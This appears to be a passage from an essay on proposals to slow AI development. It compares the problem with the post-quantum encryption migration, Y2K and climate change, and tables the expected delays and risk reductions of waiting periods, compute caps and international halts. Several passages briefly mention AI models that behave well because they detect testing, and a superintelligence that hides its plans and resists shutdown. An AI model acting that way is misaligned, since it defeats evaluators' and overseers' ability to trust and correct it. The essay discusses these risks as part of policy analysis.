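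The attack matters more for how it scales with key length. Cryptographers had believed that lengthening these keys made a quantum attack exponentially harder. Security against the new attack grows much more slowly with key length, so longer keys would be a weaker remedy if somebody found a practical version. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group expects improvements to the attack soon, though they may never threaten real keys.

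The group, made up of outside cryptographers, still recommends switching, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old encryption. It suggests combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break them all, and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace the encryption. A hospital that follows this advice can recover from a wrong choice without spending another eight years. Boaz Barak makes a similar case for many layers of AI safety, since he also assumes that some will fail.

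Two days later the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up the switch immediately. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI developers had privately disclosed discoveries that affect encryption in use today. US agencies haven't said which systems are affected, and *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes them as saying there is no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the call.

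In Mosca's sum, Z should be the time until anyone can break the encryption by any method. An AI might find a method that runs on ordinary computers, so organisations may have less time to switch encryption than the forecasts for quantum computers imply. Slower AI progress would give them longer.

It would also slow the testing of the replacements. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks there couldn't be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it breaks all of them, because cryptographers are still choosing the new ones. People would also have to check the results. Claude developed an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key encryption, in about a week. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), two researchers needed nearly a month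 to be confident that the mathematics was right. Plans to have AI do most of the safety research would also be limited by how fast people can check its work.

### How far does the comparison hold?

Both threats have uncertain dates, and preparing for either takes years. People who wait for proof that the danger is close will probably start too late, as the hospital did.

The public may also get less information about quantum computing and AI just when it most needs to act. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Aaronson predicted in December 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing estimates of the quantum computer needed to break real encryption, and thought they might have stopped already. He cited the precedent of March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and told only the military. AI developers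 already withhold some of the evidence about their own pace, as Anthropic did with METR's study.

Mosca's inequality applies roughly to superintelligence too, in that people are late if preparing takes longer than the time left. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers to solve alignment, and his group thinks AI could surpass top experts at nearly everything before 2028. On those figures, people are many years late unless AI can do much of the research. If, as Amodei thinks, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, they are only slightly late.

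These sums are much less reliable than the hospital's, because nobody can list the remaining problems in alignment the way a hospital can list its computers and estimate how long each will take to update. Safety research also depends on AI progress, since researchers need capable models to study, whereas cryptographers designed the new schemes without a large quantum computer.

Cryptographers also know what they are defending against. They can write down Shor's algorithm and count the steps it would need to break a given key. They can't rule out a better algorithm, as Anthropic's results showed, but they can publish a scheme and invite everyone to attack it. Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break SIKE. Researchers run similar exercises in which they search for flaws planted in AI models, but a model, unlike an encryption scheme, may behave well because it picks up signs that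 it is being tested.

A quantum computer also has no goals. It factors the numbers its owner gives it, and the owner has to obtain the encrypted data and choose which files to decrypt. Governments can try to deter or arrest that owner. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might choose its own targets, hide its plans and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

The damage from quantum code-breaking would also be easier to survive than damage from superintelligence. Aaronson told Shah that code-breaking could cause serious economic and social disruption but doesn't threaten people physically the way nuclear weapons do. Schneier argues that society could adapt even if every form of public-key encryption failed. Mobile phone networks already rely on shared secret keys, and people could collect such keys in person from a shop. In Mosca's sum, being six years late exposes six years of records,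 but the harm from being that late with superintelligence might be permanent.

A company can also do much to protect its own data from quantum computers, whatever its competitors do, but a careful AI developer can't protect itself from a careless one. This helps explain why security experts mostly ask for faster upgrades and rarely ask quantum companies to slow down. People who want to slow AI have no finished upgrade that they could ask everyone to install instead.

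The encryption problem is therefore easier in almost every respect, and it still took thirty years to get the first standards. But most of those years passed before anyone with authority asked for a solution, which weakens the case that people would also waste extra time before superintelligence. After NIST's call in 2016, the standards took eight years. Adoption was then fast in some places, as a few large companies made the change without most of their users noticing. The Blaze cites a Cloudflare figure that the new encryption already protects well over 60% of human web traffic to Cloudflare's network.

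This suggests that a slowdown in AI would do more good if governments and companies agreed at the start who would do the safety work and by when. Short slowdowns also look less adequate, because if safety standards for superintelligence took as long as NIST's, a two-year delay would provide only a quarter of the time needed.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Organisations around the world spent years fixing them, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

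The fixed date made preparing for Y2K much easier. Everyone knew when the programs would fail, so managers could plan backwards from that date and nobody could argue for an extra year. SecurityWeek quotes John Farley, who works in cyber insurance, as calling the arrival of code-breaking quantum computers the "polar opposite". *What Y2K Can Teach Us About Q-Day* partly blames the slow move to new encryption on the lack of a deadline.

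Governments can set a deadline even when nobody knows when a threat will arrive, as NIST did with 2030 and 2035. A calendar deadline would work less well for AI, because the capabilities might arrive first. A government could instead require safeguards before a model reaches a particular capability, such as a set level of automated research. Companies would then have a clear deadline even though nobody could predict its date, provided evaluators could tell when a model was getting close.

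### Climate change

Dahlgren notes in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that people worried about AI and people worried about climate change both talk about points of no return. For AI this is usually when systems begin to improve themselves, and for the climate it is a temperature beyond which some changes become irreversible.

The dangers from climate change and superintelligence grow differently. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so warming depends mainly on the total amount people have emitted. Every tonne a country avoids emitting helps a little, even if it starts late and other countries do nothing. People can also measure the damage as it builds up and adjust their plans. The danger from superintelligence may come mostly from a single transition. Half the necessary safety work might then remove much less than half of the risk, and people might see too little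 damage beforehand to realize that the work was falling short.

Visible damage hasn't led to quick action on climate change. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and yearly emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Dahlgren suspects that climate change and AI risk both now need political will more than new technical ideas. She quotes Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, as saying that about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the danger from misaligned AI. If he is right, developers could use even a short delay to put those measures in place. Hubinger and Lifland would disagree, because they think important parts of alignment remain unsolved.

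### An alien arrival

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply. Russell used an earlier version in a 2014 newspaper article he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

Russell's comparison is the only one of these in which the threat is more intelligent than people and has plans of its own. He argues that an arrival decades away would still be a reason to start preparing at once. Some forecasters now expect superintelligence in much less than 30 years.

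The aliens, however, would choose when to arrive, and people could only prepare. Superintelligence will arrive only if people build it, so they are more like Bostrom's heart patient, who can decide when to have the operation. They can also study weaker systems before they build stronger ones, whereas they could not study aliens who were still on their way.

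## How much time would the proposed slowdowns buy?

The slowdowns proposed in 2026 would delay superintelligence by anywhere from a few days to more than a decade. Most of their supporters call them "pacing", meaning deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without necessarily stopping progress. People who agree that AI companies should pace themselves can therefore want very different slowdowns.

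### From an open letter to an international halt

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, as quoted by the AI Futures Project. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, or name a speed they would consider safe. The letter doesn't delay AI development by itself, but such tools would let governments act faster if they later decided to slow it.

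*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China slowing AI development together. Countries convert their data centres so that the centres can run existing models but not develop new ones, and all AI research becomes public. The plan also includes an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction", because either country could use the overhang from a long slowdown to race ahead if the agreement collapsed.

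About a week after the letter, the group suggested four measures that the US government could take alone:

1. Pause temporarily, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
2. Require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research.
3. Let companies use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research.
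4. Limit the existential risk that each company may run, for instance to 1% a month.

The group sees the pause as a stopgap, since companies could use it to stockpile data for later training. It considers the risk limit the best rule if assessors can apply it well, but admits that 1% a month is enormously high. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If the 1% is spread evenly over the month, the AI limit allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, for a failure that could mean human extinction.

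In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global agreement. In November, he outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

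Colleagues of Yudkowsky and Soares drafted the most restrictive proposal, an international agreement that others call Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of calculations used to train any model, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to catch cheating. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

The table compares the proposals.

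| Proposal | Expected delay | Risk reduction its authors expect |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None by itself | No estimate |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | No estimate |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to that of nearly all white-collar work | No estimate |
| Amodei's 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months | No estimate for this measure |
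| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year | Probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover |
| US limit on each company's risk | About a year | Chance of takeover falls from 75% to about 40% |
| Plan A | Superintelligence around 2040 | About a 15% chance of catastrophe remains |
| Plan S | No end date | No estimate |

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the delays in rows two to four. The cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Only two of the proposals include a figure for the remaining risk, and both figures are their authors' judgments.

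Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not buy the extra year or two that he uses as a standard. They ran the same takeoff model separately, continuing it to superintelligence, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

In their results, a 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, and a 60-day wait produces 2.1. If longer waits also produced about two days of delay per day, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months. Amodei's proposed agency could impose one, but the law he describes doesn't require it.

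### Why the delays differ so much

While a company waits to use its newest model, its researchers keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but the delay is shorter because Anthropic would still make progress during each wait.

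As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose people working without AI would need 180 days of research to build each new model. The newest model makes research twice as fast at the first step, then three, six and twelve times as fast at the next three. The model before those four made research 1.5 times as fast. The last column shows a cap on computing power that halves the speed of research throughout.

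| Step | Days with no rule | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | At half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 93.5 | 105 | 180 |
| Second | 60 | 64.7 | 80 | 120 |
| Third | 30 | 37 | 60 | 60 |
| Fourth | 15 | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 195 | 217.2 | 275 | 390 |

In the first step, a 60-day wait delays research by only 15 days, because researchers do 90 days' worth of work with the older model while they wait and would have done 120 with the new one. The delay is longer at the third step because the newest model is twice as fast as the one before. If each new model made research only a tenth faster than the last, a 60-day wait would delay research by five or six days per step. The older-model rule works the same way, which is why the AI Futures Project expects it to have the largest effect if takeoff is fast.

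A cap on computing power slows research from the first day. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research. If quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, as in Gan's model, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve the speed.

In the example, the cap produces a longer total delay than the 60-day wait, but most of the cap's extra time comes early, as in Gan's simulations. With the wait, more than half of the extra time comes in the last two steps. This fits the view of elifland and romeo (2026), who conclude in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that caps slow progress immediately while lags work better in the long run, and who would ideally combine the two.

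Anthropic's six-week delay has much less effect because it postpones one training run while the rest of the company's research continues. When the run begins, the researchers can include whatever they have learned in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The six weeks may still be worth more than two or three days. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic postponed the run from November to January mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. If Anthropic would otherwise have done that work after training the model, the model will be safer when it first exists, even if superintelligence arrives on almost the same date. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished an early stage of training on one set of models and would have spent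 the six weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell, which is a good reason to want embedded evaluators.

### How uncertain are the estimates?

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges of possible outcomes. He also assumes that the 60 to 90 day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he acknowledges is generous. The fastest of the safety laws described earlier took more than a year to come into force. If the waiting period took as long to introduce, it would probably start too late to delay its first target, the point when AI replaces the best human researchers, which Lifland's group expects during 2027.

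The rule would also need careful wording, because if it applied only to models significantly better than the previous one, a company could avoid ever waiting by releasing many small improvements. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up. The company would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the new version, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find. Training could continue during the wait, partly to avoid an overhang.

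The takeoff model is a large source of uncertainty. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves much more slowly than the AI Futures Project assumes at judging whether a promising experimental result has real value. With no slowdown, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything then arrives in February 2029. With the AI Futures Project's faster rate of improvement, it arrives in June 2027. This one assumption changes the date by 20 months, more than any delay estimated for measures the United States could take alone.

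If ronbodkin's slower estimate is right, safety researchers will have more time even without a new law, and a waiting period will add less. If takeoff is faster than expected, a waiting period will add more, but researchers will have less time to begin with. The delays in the table are therefore more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

### Limit computing power, or demand proof of safety?

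People who want to slow AI progress disagree about what a company should have to do to keep developing AI. Some would have it limit the computing power it spends on capability research. Others would have it make a safety case, a detailed argument that its model won't cause serious harm or escape human control, and stop development if outside auditors find the argument unconvincing.

Amodei favours blocking models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. This approach is appealing because it slows a company down only when there is a danger. It also gives the company an incentive to make its models safer, which a limit on computing power mostly doesn't.

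The AI Futures Project wrote in August that a good system of this kind would be better than fixed shares of computing power, because it would allow fast progress while AI was safe and save the slowdown for later, when AI systems could help with safety research. But the group already doubted that assessors could do the job well, and in November its blog published an argument against relying on them now.

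*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. A company with poor security can also cause harm without using a dangerous model, because someone else could steal the model, or the methods for building it, and use them.

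Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them for approval, so dangerous development might continue with official permission. Without a clear standard, regulators could also favour some companies over others.

A promise to stop later does little to persuade a rival. Westover argues that a company shows it is serious by making a real sacrifice now. If everyone waits for a warning sign, it may come too late for governments to negotiate an agreement. Westover would rather start with a blunt rule, such as a ban on using models from the past six months for AI research, and use the time to develop a science of risk assessment.

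Limits on computing power need judgment too, because somebody has to decide what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips and sort the jobs using AI and human review. An independent auditor would check the totals before the company published them. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they have no precise definition and are not very confident in any given detail.

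Still, an auditor can check how a company used its chips last month far more easily than whether its next model will turn against it. Gan also found that, in his model, a government loses little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities. Safety cases lack this advantage, because auditors have to understand the danger before they can judge one.

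Both sides want assessors inside the companies, and Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models despite expecting disputes over its decisions. The disagreement is partly about timing. If AI research is about to become fully automated, Westover's argument for a blunt rule now is stronger, because a good system of safety cases doesn't exist yet. If full automation is five or ten years away, it would make more sense to build that system first.

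### When is restraint worth its cost?

In his March essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) looks more closely at capability restraint, the ability to hold back AI development, which was one part of his earlier model of the race. He works at Anthropic, but the views in the essay are his own.

Nobody can promise that safety research will always keep up with AI progress, so developers need some way to stop when it falls behind. Risk evaluation also depends on this restraint, because knowing about a danger is of little use to a developer that can't hold back.

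Restraint also depends on risk evaluation and safety research. A developer that can't evaluate risk won't know when to stop, and one that stops without doing safety research is no better prepared when it starts again. If it stops too early, it gives up benefits for little safety. If it stops alone, a less careful rival may take the lead. An agreement that binds everyone avoids that problem, but someone has to monitor chips and research around the world, and they could misuse this power.

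Some proposals would build the ability to slow AI progress but not use it yet. The think tank IFP wants the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere, for example into new applications of existing AI. IFP wants to wait because more advanced AI could bring faster economic growth and new cures for diseases.

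Leicht (2026) also prefers adjusting the speed of AI progress to halting it, and *Putting Pacing Into Practice* argues that stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht expects the government to try pacing soon, but warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version if nobody works out the details first.

In both cases, the threshold could pass before anyone agrees that it has. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time people agree AI has automated software engineering, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. In August, the project's members disagreed about whether to start slowing down aggressively right away, but all wanted to try moderate measures.

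### Would a slowdown do more harm than good?

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause could end AI progress for a long time. On this view, recent progress depends on enormous and growing investment, which would vanish if investors lost confidence, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive progress. It also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

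This objection is stronger against a full pause than against limits on computing power. Under the 70% rule, companies could keep selling access to their models, and might have more computing power to sell than they do now. Investment could still fall, because investors would lose some of the profits they expect from better models.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace finds it hard to understand the fear that paused AI development would never restart. She compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people will probably remember that they want it. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. That is convincing if the risk of catastrophe is high, but less so to someone who thinks the risk is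 a fraction of a percent and has a relative waiting for a cure.

The other common objection is that China would catch up. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage is its AI computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly takes the place of researchers, so the United States could slow down for a while and still speed up later.

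Even if China pooled its computing power and three American companies split the US total equally, each company would have three times as much as all of China. The argument depends much more on the United States keeping its advantage in chips than on American companies pooling their computing power. That advantage could shrink if export controls failed.

Häggström has the opposite complaint, that the proposed slowdown is too small. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and the essay's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h, but decided after the November essay that 85 would have been more accurate. Someone who thinks AI development has to stop will see little value in a 14-day wait, except perhaps as practice. Lifland values it as practice and also considers the delay itself "non-negligible".

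### Where companies and governments stand

Anthropic has gone further in public than its main rivals, but it still opposes a pause. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The company has started working with embedded evaluators and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

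Amodei presents the six-week delay as a large sacrifice, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is indeed a lot relative to that gap, but it is very little of the years that Lifland thinks alignment needs.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum standard and let states go further. Both also think companies that obey the law should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. But Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate", and points out that its attempt to lead on safety also encourages others to race.

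According to Amodei, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis between the two countries, and evaluators could check whether a company keeps its promises. Neither would slow AI progress unless someone also set a limit.

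The AI Futures Project thinks the US government would need almost no preparation to require companies to slow down, though some measures may need Congress to act. Companies would find it harder to arrange a slowdown among themselves. Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.
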